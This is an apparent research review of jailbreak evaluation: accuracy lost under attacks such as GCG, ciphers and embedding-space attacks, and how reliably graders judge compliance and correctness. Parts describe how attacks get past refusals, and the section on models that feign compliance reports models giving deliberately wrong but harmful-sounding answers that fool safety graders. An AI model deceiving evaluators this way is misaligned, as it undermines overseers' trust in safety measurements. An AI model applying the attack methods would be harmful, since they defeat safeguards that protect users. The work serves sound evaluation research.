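| Model | GPQA, no attack | GPQA, average under attack | WMDP-Bio, no attack | WMDP-Bio, average under attack | Average loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 24.3% |
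| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 7.7% |

With "maximum thinking", which let the model reason at length before answering, Opus 4.6 under attack scored higher on GPQA than Opus 4.5 did without an attack. For someone who wants correct answers, a strong model that loses a little accuracy under attack can be more useful than a weaker model that loses none.

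Most of the remaining 7.7% comes from one benchmark, on planning the steps of DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss over the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. The cloning scores without an attack are all consistent with a test of 33 questions, in which one question changes the score by about three percentage points.

Attacks generally reduced accuracy more on tasks that need reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark depends on reasoning by comparing unattacked models that answered at once with models that reasoned first. Reasoning first raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on WMDP-Bio and 25 on GPQA. On average across all the models, the attacks removed 12.0% of accuracy on WMDP-Bio and 21.8% on GPQA. They call this pattern only suggestive because they had just five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

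The loss was much larger in a preliminary experiment with longer tasks. The team gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training a set of biology research tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other copies of the model. Nine attacks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question benchmarks. Each attack was tested on only 30 tasks. The researchers also had to improvise ways to adapt the attacks to long tasks, so a skilled attacker might lower the score less.

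### Why the two results differ

Part of the gap between 91% and 7.7% exists because the 91% is the worst result among eight attacks, while the 7.7% is a mean over 28 attacks and five benchmarks. Some attacks in the 2025 study barely reduced accuracy, and a few in the 2026 study still reduced it substantially, even for the best model.

The attacks also differed in kind. Zhu and colleagues built all of theirs from fixed templates, without a second language model to rewrite the question, so their set did not include the rephrasing attacks that caused the largest accuracy losses of 2025. Nineteen of the 28 encode the request in a cipher, which the model has to decode before it can answer. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the request, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku could not.

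This may also explain why greater ability helped in one study and not in the other. A better model can decode a cipher that a weaker one can't, but it can't recover information that a rewriting step has deleted. The Llama models also covered a narrower range of ability. Without an attack, the 405-billion-parameter version scored 95.1% on the school problems and the 70-billion version 93.9%, so any effect of ability on the accuracy lost to attacks would be hard to see.

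For each attack and for the unattacked baseline, the 2026 team tried ten prompts, such as telling the model to reason first or to decode the text first, and kept the best score. Using a single prompt would have understated the attacked models' accuracy by several percentage points for most attacks. An attacker would also try different prompts, but would have to choose among them by practising on questions with known answers, whereas the researchers used the answer key to choose the best one.

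The multiple-choice format also helped the attacked models. In the two-turn prompts, the model saw the answer options in plain text even when a cipher hid the question, so it could make an informed guess without decoding the question. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Haiku's 55.1% under attack may therefore reflect much less knowledge than it seems to.

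The most important difference for embedding-space attacks is whether the model was refusing before the attack. Nikolić and colleagues attacked models that refused the questions. The Anthropic team put attack text around harmless questions that Claude would have answered anyway, and measured accuracy whether or not the attack could have overcome a refusal. Their figures show how much accuracy is lost because of the extra text, but their experiment would not detect any additional loss from overcoming a refusal.

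### Reasons to expect a small tax

Neither team changed the model's input vectors directly, but some of their text attacks resemble embedding-space attacks. GCG is the closest. Like Schwinn and colleagues' attack, it tries to make the model begin its response by agreeing, and it leaves the question intact.

Attacks that leave the question intact reduced accuracy only slightly in the 2026 study. GCG strings had almost no effect on the accuracy of any of the Claude models. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 2% of its accuracy when a different optimised string was placed before the question. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model can ignore the string and answer the question as usual.

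The evidence on length points in the same direction. Attacks that added more tokens generally reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The typical attack added thousands of tokens, while Schwinn and colleagues used 1 to 20 soft tokens in their Harry Potter tests. How unusual the added text was, as measured by perplexity, made no clear difference once the team accounted for length.

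Work on models' internal states suggests that overcoming refusal needn't damage recall. The experiments in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed the direction in a model's internal activity that is most associated with refusal. The accuracy of six models on 1,000 MMLU questions changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, and some scores rose slightly. Like an embedding-space attack, this method is continuous and acts on the same model that gives the answer.

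### Reasons to expect a larger tax

The comparison with optimised text has a serious weakness because none of that text was fitted to the Claude models. The GCG strings in the 2026 study came from an existing collection, and the optimised prefix was fitted to a separate safety filter. Claude could probably ignore both and still answer correctly, because the questions were harmless. An embedding-space attack, by contrast, is fitted to the model that writes the answer and succeeds only if it changes what that model does.

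The 2025 study provides a fairer comparison because its GCG strings were fitted to Llama models that did refuse. On the school problems, GCG succeeded about as often as TAP, but their accuracy losses were very different. TAP's was among the highest, so GCG's must have been much lower. This is probably the best available evidence that embedding-space attacks cause little accuracy loss, although GCG uses real tokens.

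Soft tokens can also lie far from anything in the model's training data. The perplexity result is weak evidence about them, because even the strangest text in that experiment consisted of tokens the model was trained on. Large perturbations often make answers worse. A model lost nearly all its MMLU accuracy when the questions followed a vector that stored a whole passage, which shows that an optimised vector can interfere with later answers.

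Removing a refusal direction may impair reasoning more than recall. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), doing so generally lowered the scores of four models on competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond and a set of hard reasoning problems. The paper suggests that the direction partly overlaps with the model's general abilities. The MMLU experiment could have missed such an effect because it allowed the models only four tokens per answer, too few for written reasoning.

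The optimised prefix that lowered accuracy so little on multiple-choice questions also did much more damage in the long research tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's text displacing the task instructions, not to the model becoming less capable. The user would still get worse work, and soft tokens that push a model towards a stock opening might interfere with its instructions similarly.

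Together, these results make an accuracy loss as high as 91% unlikely for a short, lightly optimised embedding-space attack on factual questions. They aren't enough to estimate the loss on multi-step problems or from an attack that has run for thousands of optimisation steps, where it could be large.

### The nearest direct tests

No study published by December 2026 appears to have measured the jailbreak tax of an embedding-space attack that targets an agreeing opening to the model's response. Two studies have measured accuracy under related attacks, but in both, the researchers fitted the attack to correct answers, which would tend to raise accuracy.

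Che and colleagues attacked the original Llama 3 as a control, but for that model they report only the best score from their six tampering attacks, which was about the same as its score without an attack. The embedding-space attack could have scored much lower without changing the reported figure.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of which they had trained on data with hazardous biology filtered out. They fitted perturbations at five depths in the network, including the input embeddings, to make the models answer 32 biology questions correctly. On other multiple-choice questions, the attack was surprisingly effective even against the filtered models, which should have had little knowledge of the subject. The attack failed when the team scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options. The team suspects that the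 attack had taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

A multiple-choice test of an embedding-space attack could therefore make the tax look too low, because better guessing would hide lost knowledge. Open questions with short factual answers, like those in Schwinn and colleagues' Harry Potter test, would avoid this problem. That test's scores seem to imply a tax of only about 10%, but the attacked model had many attempts at each question and the original model had one.

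## Do graders recognise compliance in attacked outputs?

Automatic graders rarely mistake a plain refusal for compliance, but they make many more errors once a model stops refusing. They count some useless responses as successes and miss some real compliance. False successes matter most for the 100% result, which counts a request as successful if the grader flags any one of 20 responses. This section covers only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were factually correct.

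### False positives and precision

A false positive is an output that a grader labels a success although people applying the same standard would not. The false-positive rate is the share of unsuccessful outputs that get the label. Precision is the share of labelled successes that are real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}}$$

Recall is the share of real successes that the grader finds.

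In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured precision and recall on 596 outputs from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. The second column of the table is calculated from the published scores.

| Grader | Outputs labelled harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 83.5% | 97.4% |
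| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The same outputs would give a success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the grader. The last three graders are small general-purpose models given a short prompt that Gao didn't tune, so stronger models may do better. The HarmBench classifier, which graded the embedding-space attacks in *Soft Prompt Threats*, has a false-positive rate of about 16% on this set.

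Precision also depends on how often the attack really works. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the relationship, with $\pi$ for the share of outputs that are real successes, $\eta$ for recall and $\phi$ for the false-positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta + (1-\pi)\phi}$$

If the HarmBench classifier kept the same error rates, its precision would fall from 83.5% to about 40% for an attack that works 10% of the time, and to 6% for one that works 1% of the time. So a grader that looks reliable on a balanced test set can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports for a weak attack.

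### The Coin Flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 study from Schwinn's group, tested graders on harder material. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods: asking directly, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a grader's verdicts as feedback, the rephrasing attack PAIR, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 versions of a request with random spelling changes.

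A fine-tuned grader model from the StrongREJECT project first screened the outputs. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged outputs from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with ratings of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four other graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

The main test balanced harmful and harmless outputs within each pairing of model and attack, which left 2,746 outputs and meant that guessing would score 50%. Many of the graders' scores were close to that. On directly prompted outputs, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

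A badly chosen cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" doesn't explain the result. The researchers checked this using AUROC, the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen harmful output a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on the cut-off. On Llama 3.1's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for the feedback version of GCG to 0.64 for ordinary GCG.

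Human labellers judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs (about 22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but it also states that higher scores were rarer. Nearly four in five of the first grader's successes in this set were therefore false positives, although this figure depends on the mix of attacks.

### Why "near chance" describes contested cases

The researchers labelled only the outputs that the first grader had flagged, so these accuracies don't describe how graders perform on all outputs. They labelled only these to save effort, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal, but this also removed the cases that graders find easy.

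An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and the first grader flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 90 harmless ones. A second grader that made exactly the same decisions would grade 900 of the 1,000 outputs correctly (90%), but only 90 of the 180 flagged outputs (50%), because it would label all of those harmful. Graders could therefore do well overall and still produce the "coin flip" result if they share many of the first grader's mistakes.

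Contested cases still matter because only flagged outputs can count as successes. If most flagged outputs are false positives, most of the reported successes are wrong, even if the grader correctly identifies thousands of refusals.

The study also found that people did not rate outputs from late in an attack's optimisation as more harmful than early ones. The first grader's screening limits this result too, because it removed most refusals and left early outputs in which the model already seemed to comply. The result suggests that further optimisation does little to make the content more harmful once a model has begun to comply, though it may still make compliance more frequent.

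The study didn't test embedding-space attacks, which the authors suggest for future work. They also warn that the garbled text from models with circuit breakers may be harder to grade. Two of these models are among the 100% results.

### Agreement among graders

Using several graders is of limited help. For some requests in the Coin Flip data, the four graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

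The reason is that graders tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ graders have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight graders were worth about 3.5, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders were worth between 2.0 and 2.4. These studies concern grading in general rather than attacked outputs, but the Coin Flip results suggest that the problem is at least as bad there.

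### Twenty chances to be wrong

A cumulative success rate gives the grader many opportunities to make a false positive. If the model never complies, the grader has a false-positive rate of $f$, and $n$ checks are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

For a grader with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one positive is enough to count a request as a success, the grader would credit the attack with about that share of requests even if every output were unsuccessful.

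Checks on the same request are rarely independent, which lowers the figure. If all 20 responses were identical and the grader always gave the same text the same verdict, the chance of a false success would stay at 5%. More realistically, suppose a quarter of requests tend to produce misleading responses, with a false-positive rate of 20%, and the others never do. The average rate is still 5%, but the chance of a false success over 20 checks is about 25%. The 20 checks in *Soft Prompt Threats* were snapshots of a single run, so their results were almost certainly correlated to some degree.

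*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found that current language-model graders changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts when they received the same case again. Repeated checks with such a grader add false successes even if the response hasn't changed.

The false-positive rate is hard to estimate. The HarmBench classifier had a rate of 16% on its validation set, and at that rate 20 independent checks would produce at least one false success for 97% of requests. The rate could be far lower on a set of mostly clear refusals. Responses to embedding-space attacks are probably closer to the validation set, because the attack makes the model begin by agreeing, regardless of what it writes next. The 100% figure could therefore include many false successes, but nobody has published the human labels needed to count them.

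Repeated attempts also produce more real successes, even without an attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put 160 requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 with no attack, sampling 50 responses to each at a very high randomness setting. Their grader found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study reported 88% for its best attack on the same model, counting successes over about 50 tries. The comparison is rough, because the graders weren't identical and many of the requests were fairly harmless.

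### An audit of responses to altered embeddings

The closest human check on embedding-space attacks is in Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which added random noise to the embeddings of harmful requests. The noise wasn't optimised towards a target, so this method is related to the attack but weaker. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B wrote 4 million short responses, one to each of 10,000 noisy versions of each of 400 requests. The HarmBench classifier and Granite Guardian, a small safety model, graded them. Biroli then labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the graders' verdicts, counting partial or degraded harmful content as harmful and leaving out 37 unclear cases.

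| What counts as a success | Precision | Requests with at least one success, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian flags the response | 14% | 400 |
| The HarmBench classifier flags it | 79% | 395 |
| Both flag it | 88% | 361 |

The cumulative success rate was 100% by Granite Guardian's verdicts, but six out of seven of the responses it flagged were harmless. The false positives were concentrated on certain requests. For the 20 requests that were hardest to break, Biroli checked 97 responses that only Granite Guardian had flagged and found that two were harmful. On such requests, a high cumulative rate mostly reflects the grader repeating the same mistake.

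Requiring both graders to agree improved precision, so agreement is useful, though not proof. It also missed more harmful responses. Of the harmful responses that at least one grader flagged, the HarmBench classifier flagged only 30% and Granite Guardian 85%.

Both graders probably missed many more harmful responses. Of 96 responses that neither had flagged, three were harmful. If the same share of all 3.8 million unflagged responses were harmful, there would be about 120,000 of them, compared with roughly 29,000 among the flagged responses. An estimate based on three responses is very uncertain, but even the low end of its confidence interval, about 1%, would mean more harmful responses than the graders caught. Granite Guardian's overall rate of 4.4% may therefore be roughly right, because its false positives happen to offset the successful attacks it missed.

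These labels imply a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the HarmBench classifier, compared with 16% in Gao's test. Most of the noisy requests presumably led to refusals or other responses that were easy to recognise as harmless. The same grader's error rate can therefore differ by a factor of more than 100 between sets of outputs.

### Garbled text and style

Some outputs from attacked models look like successes but are not. *GuidedBench* (2025) identifies several types of false positive, including garbled text, answers based on a misreading of the request, and responses that agree at first and then refuse. All three occur under embedding-space attacks. Llama 2's fraud guide is an example of the second type.

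Graders can mistake even empty output for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose grader flagged responses made up entirely of markers for an unknown word or the end of a text, which the researchers had to filter out. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that attacks using strings of nonsense cause more false positives than others, because they confuse the model into making things up. If so, comparing two attacks with the same grader can favour the one that produces worse text.

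One remedy is to check whether an output is a proper response before judging whether it is harmful. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) uses a separate language-model grader to remove gibberish, repetition, unfilled templates and text copied from the prompt. This filter would suit embedding-space attacks well, since they are known to sometimes produce repetitive text, but it wouldn't catch a fluent answer to the wrong question.

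Style can also make graders miss compliance. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 outputs, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, but the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful outputs in story form, compared with 12% of the originals. Bullet points made little difference. An attack that tends to produce numbered lists could therefore score higher than one that produces narratives, even if both elicit the same content.

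### Correcting a success rate

The simplest correction multiplies the reported rate by the grader's precision:

$$\text{corrected rate} \approx \text{reported rate} \times \text{precision}$$

On Gao's data, this correction lowers the HarmBench classifier's figure from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. In one comparison in the Coin Flip study, it moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of the attacks to the lowest.

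The correction ignores missed successes, so it can't rescue a grader with low recall. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that uses both kinds of error. With $r$ for the reported rate, and $\eta$ and $\phi$ as before, it is

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{r - \phi}{\eta - \phi}$$

As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, this becomes unstable when the grader barely separates the two classes. For a grader that is right 55% of the time on balanced data, the denominator is 0.1, so a small error in measuring $\phi$ can shift the result by ten times as much.

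The error rates also have to come from outputs similar to the ones being corrected for. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that their panel of graders flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of harmful ones in a set of 859 attacked outputs. On the full benchmark, the panel flagged only 18.65% of attacked responses. With these numbers, the formula gives an impossible corrected rate of about −42%. The safe responses in the smaller set must have been much harder to grade than those in the full benchmark.

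Neither formula directly fits a cumulative rate, because the errors occur per response and the rate counts requests. A request is a true success if at least one of its flagged responses actually complies. If precision is $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of this with $k$ flagged responses is $1-(1-p)^k$. At the 22% precision in the Coin Flip data, one flagged response gives 22% confidence that the model complied, five give 71%, and ten give 92%. The Coin Flip paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

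A stricter rule would count an attack on a request as successful only if the grader flags several of the responses. In the earlier example, with 20 independent checks and a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of a false success falls from 64% to 26% if the rule requires two flagged responses, and to 8% if it requires three. The rule would also discard an attack that worked only once, which is a serious drawback when testing whether an unlearned model can leak a fact.

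Both approaches work badly when false positives cluster. At the 2% precision Biroli found on the hardest requests, ten flagged responses would give only about 18% confidence that at least one was flagged correctly, and less if they all repeated the same misleading text. Human labels on responses from the attack itself would avoid these assumptions. A test with 100 requests and 20 checks produces 2,000 responses, less than a third of the number people labelled for the Coin Flip study.

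## Can graders tell correct instructions from plausible wrong ones?

Most graders can't tell correct instructions from plausible wrong ones, and few were built to. In a test published in September 2026, five existing graders accepted 57% to 96% of the answers that models had written to look harmful but be wrong. A new method that looks up each step on the web accepted 42%. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody separately checked how many of the answers were wrong.

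### What graders score

The HarmBench classifier, which graded the embedding-space attacks behind the 100% result, counts a response as a success if the model appears to attempt the harmful task, even if the content is incorrect. Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Easy*, follow the same principle. They rate how actionable a response is ($f_A$) and how informative ($f_I$), each from 0 to 1, and give any response that doesn't refuse a score of

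$$\sqrt{f_A \cdot f_I}$$

They explain in a footnote that they put the relevance of the information above its correctness. A detailed but incorrect answer, such as a bread recipe that calls for a cup of salt, could therefore get full marks.

Human labellers often follow a similar rule. The labelling guide in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) counts an attempt to fulfil a harmful request as harmful compliance "even when it helps little". That is reasonable in a study of refusals, because even an unhelpful attempt shows that the model didn't refuse.

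Souly and colleagues built their StrongREJECT grader to deal with attacks that get past a refusal but produce nothing useful. It scores refusals as zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are, so a wrong answer can still score well if it is detailed and plausible.

Graders sometimes accept obvious errors. *Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model, asked for help with writing hate mail, recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays and suggests posting the letter to the wind. StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier and two other graders labelled the answer harmful, while a human did not. This is one hand-picked example, but the team has released 5,000 misleading or nonsensical answers that it says most current graders mislabel. A grader that misses errors this obvious is unlikely to notice a wrong quantity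 in an otherwise credible procedure.

### Separating hallucinated from harmful answers

An early attempt to fix this was BabyBLUE, a benchmark and set of graders that Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*. They argue that many reported successes are hallucinations, which they sort into four types: output that contradicts the request, drifts from what came before, gets the facts wrong, or is incoherent.

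BabyBLUE first runs the HarmBench classifier, then passes any flagged response to a second model, which has to reason about the verdict. The remaining responses go through a coherence check and then, depending on the subject, more specialised checks. If the request was for code, BabyBLUE runs it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). If the request was for scientific instructions, a model compares the response with a reference answer from a human expert.

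The coherence check tackles the weakness of perplexity with repetitive text. Part of it multiplies the perplexity by

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\text{Sim}(s_i, s_{i+1})$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the sentences, Sim measures the overlap between neighbours and $\alpha$ is a chosen weight. A text that repeats itself gets a worse score than its perplexity alone would give it. The correction is limited, though. A loop with a perplexity of 1.08 can't rise above 1.08 × (1 + α), so it would still look excellent unless $\alpha$ were large.

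Mei and colleagues had experts review 200 responses, of which the experts judged 90 harmful.

| Grader | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Harmful but missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 70 | 40 | 20 | 63.6% |
| BabyBLUE | 68 | 11 | 22 | 86.1% |

BabyBLUE removed almost three quarters of the false positives and missed only two more harmful responses. For a variant of GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with requests from Mei and colleagues' own dataset, the measured attack success rate was 51% with a refusal-phrase rule, 28% with the HarmBench classifier and 9% with BabyBLUE.

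Half of the 200 responses came from the dataset the team designed to go with its graders, so the test somewhat favored BabyBLUE. Its fact-checking also depends on the expert reference answers. Without one, the grading model relies on its own knowledge, and a small model may share the mistakes of the model it is grading.

### Checking every step

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stored reference answers with web search. It counts a response as a successful jailbreak only if the response is relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, in a workable order, and complete enough to act on. These criteria correspond to relevance, correctness and usability in the five levels of success, and add a requirement for the order of the steps.

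Their method, called SEAV, has four stages:

1. A language model copies the steps out of the response word for word and notes whether they form an ordered procedure.
2. For each step, the model searches the web and decides whether the step is factually correct and whether it helps with the request.
3. If the procedure is ordered, the model sees the steps in shuffled order and works out which ones must come before others. It then checks whether the original order respects those constraints.
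4. The model weighs all this evidence and gives the response a score from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.25 counts as a success.

In the last stage, one wrong step can fail the whole procedure if everything else depends on it, so the score isn't a simple average of the steps. But the threshold is lenient, because a score of 0.5 counts as a success even though it describes partial guidance that wouldn't reliably work.

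### Models that feign compliance

To test the method, Wu and colleagues used answers that looked right but were wrong, which they got from *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025). That paper studied models that, instead of refusing a harmful request, give an answer that sounds harmful but contains deliberate errors.

Panfilov and colleagues told each model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, and had to give one up. It could refuse (giving up helpfulness), really comply (giving up harmlessness) or fake an answer (giving up honesty). The model reasoned about the choice, picked an option and wrote its response. Across more than 80 models, many tended to fake an answer, with no clear pattern even among models from the same developer. Grok-3 rarely faked, while Grok-4 and Grok-3-mini often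 did.

A second experiment tested graders, including StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, on fake answers that models had been instructed to write. The fakes fooled every grader that reads only the output, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Llama Guard seemed to do best only because it misses a lot of harmful content in general.

Wu and colleagues took 154 responses in which the model had chosen to fake, one per request, from the multiple-choice experiment. They also built an ordering test from 137 wikiHow how-to guides on topics that a moderation tool had flagged. Each guide appeared with its steps in the original order, in another order that worked, and in an order that broke at least one dependency, such as baking the dough before mixing it.

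The table shows how often each grader accepted the fake answers, and how often it rejected a guide it had previously accepted after the steps were reordered. A good grader would score low in the first two columns and high in the third. All six graders ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. JADES splits the request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

| Grader | Fake answers accepted | Approval withdrawn, workable order | Approval withdrawn, impossible order |
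|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model grader | 57.8% | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Plain grader with web search | 57.1% | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 9.6% | 61.0% |

StrongREJECT accepted 147 of the 154 fake answers. When the steps of a guide were in an impossible order, it changed its verdict in 2 of 136 cases. Web access alone helped little. With it, the plain grader accepted one fewer fake answer, and JADES accepted slightly more with fact-checking than without. The gain seems to come from checking the steps one at a time.

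SEAV's lead is less clear on ordering than on the fake answers. Among the guides each grader had originally accepted, the plain grader with web search rejected a larger share of the impossible versions. But it had accepted only 60 originals, compared with SEAV's 136, so SEAV caught more impossible versions in total.

The detail in the fake answers helps to explain why they work so well, since a grader that rewards detail will tend to favour them. A separate model judged whether responses contained enough specific detail, such as quantities and named materials. It found that 86% of the fakes it assessed did, compared with 45% of a set of human-labelled responses that included failed attacks.

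### Earlier successes that failed the check

Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to responses that four public benchmarks had recorded as successes, keeping only ordered procedures.

| Benchmark | Earlier successes | Still valid | Reclassified as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |

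Because the samples are small, the 51.0% could be anywhere from about 38% to 64%, and the 22.1% from about 14% to 33%. Also, no expert decided whether SEAV or the earlier labels were right about the reclassified responses. Most of those responses involved wrong facts or faulty procedures, not refusals.

The JailbreakBench result is the most striking, because the set included only responses that three human labellers had unanimously called successful. Either the labellers were judging compliance rather than accuracy, or SEAV rejected many sound answers, or both.

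High agreement with human labels is therefore weak evidence that a grader can detect errors, because the grader and the labellers may both miss them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human labels on JailbreakQR. StrongREJECT matched the labels 89.5% of the time and JADES 92.3%. Both methods accepted most of the fake answers, although Mu ran them on a different model.

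### How far to trust the new method

SEAV accepted 65 of the 154 fake answers. Wu and colleagues treat these as false positives because the model had chosen to fake them, but they didn't verify that each answer was wrong.

A model's feigned answer can still be correct. Panfilov and colleagues also tested feigned answers on maths problems with known answers, reworded to sound harmful. Without intervention in the model's internal states, only about 52% of the answers became wrong. If the same rate held for the 154 responses, nearly half would be correct.

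The effect on SEAV's error rate is easy to work out. Let $q$ be the share of the 154 answers that are in fact correct, $\eta$ the share of correct answers that a grader accepts, and $\phi$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

$$\text{share accepted} = q\,\eta + (1-q)\,\phi$$

On a set of 262 responses with human labels, SEAV accepted 97.4% of those marked as successes. If it accepts correct answers at the same rate here, then $\phi$, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 42% when none of the fakes are correct, about 24% when a quarter are, and close to zero when 43% are. SEAV's error rate could therefore be almost anything up to 42%. StrongREJECT accepted every labelled success, and it would still accept 92% of the wrong answers even if $q$, the share of fakes that are correct, were 43%, so the case against it holds across this range.

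The choice of grading model matters as much as the method. SEAV accepted 41.6% of the fakes with Gemini 3 Flash and 18.2% with GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. (Both runs used the same external search service, which is why the first figure differs slightly from 42.2%.) This 23-point difference is larger than SEAV's 15-point lead over the next-best grader. Another experiment in the paper, apparently with the same model and search service, gives 29.6%. A success rate from SEAV means little unless the paper reporting it names the grading model.

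Wu and colleagues instruct the model in SEAV to lean towards treating a step as false if a web search finds no support for it. That works for common knowledge, but SEAV could reject correct details that matter for the most serious harms, because these may be hardly documented online. It could also accept a popular myth, since it has no separate filter for unreliable sources. Wu and colleagues did not test SEAV on rare facts with known answers, a test that would show how serious either problem is.

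The human checks on SEAV were small and tested only whether its scores fitted the evidence it had gathered. Three annotators reviewed 63 responses, and the majority approved SEAV's final judgment on 62 of them. If the search had returned a false claim, an annotator could have approved the score without noticing.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that correctness is sometimes the wrong standard. When a model should refuse a request outright, even a wrong answer is a failure of its safety training. They present SEAV as an addition to measures of refusal, not a replacement.

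### Comparing answers with a reference

Another approach is to write down in advance what a good answer would contain. *GuidedBench* does this for 200 harmful questions, with an average of 4.3 scoring points each. A point is either something the answer must name or an action it must explain. The grader only looks for these points, and the score is the share it finds:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{scoring points present}}{\text{scoring points listed}}$$

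Researchers had earlier claimed success rates above 90% for several of the attacks in the study. The best average score on *GuidedBench* was about 30%, but the two figures measure different things. An average of 30% could mean that three in ten answers were complete, or that every answer contained about a third of what it needed.

With the checklist, scores from different grading models varied at least 76% less than with other methods. Grading was also more accurate on certain kinds of bad output. Among responses that a classifier had sorted as garbled, *GuidedBench* wrongly credited 3.6%, compared with 36.3% for the HarmBench classifier. For responses based on a misunderstanding of the question, the figures were 7.1% and 22.2%.

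The checklist tests whether an answer contains certain points, not whether the rest of it is true. If the points for a bread recipe are "names a raising agent" and "explains how to bake the loaf", a recipe that calls for a cup of salt passes. Reference answers catch wrong quantities only if they include the right ones.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing correctness in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*. They classified responses as rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. For each request, GPT-3.5 wrote a reference answer containing the necessary steps and details, and a newer model compared the response with it. They tested five text-based attacks on four models, using 200 requests. The table averages their published success rates over all 20 combinations of attack and model.

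| Who or what graded the responses | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 38.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 35.9% |
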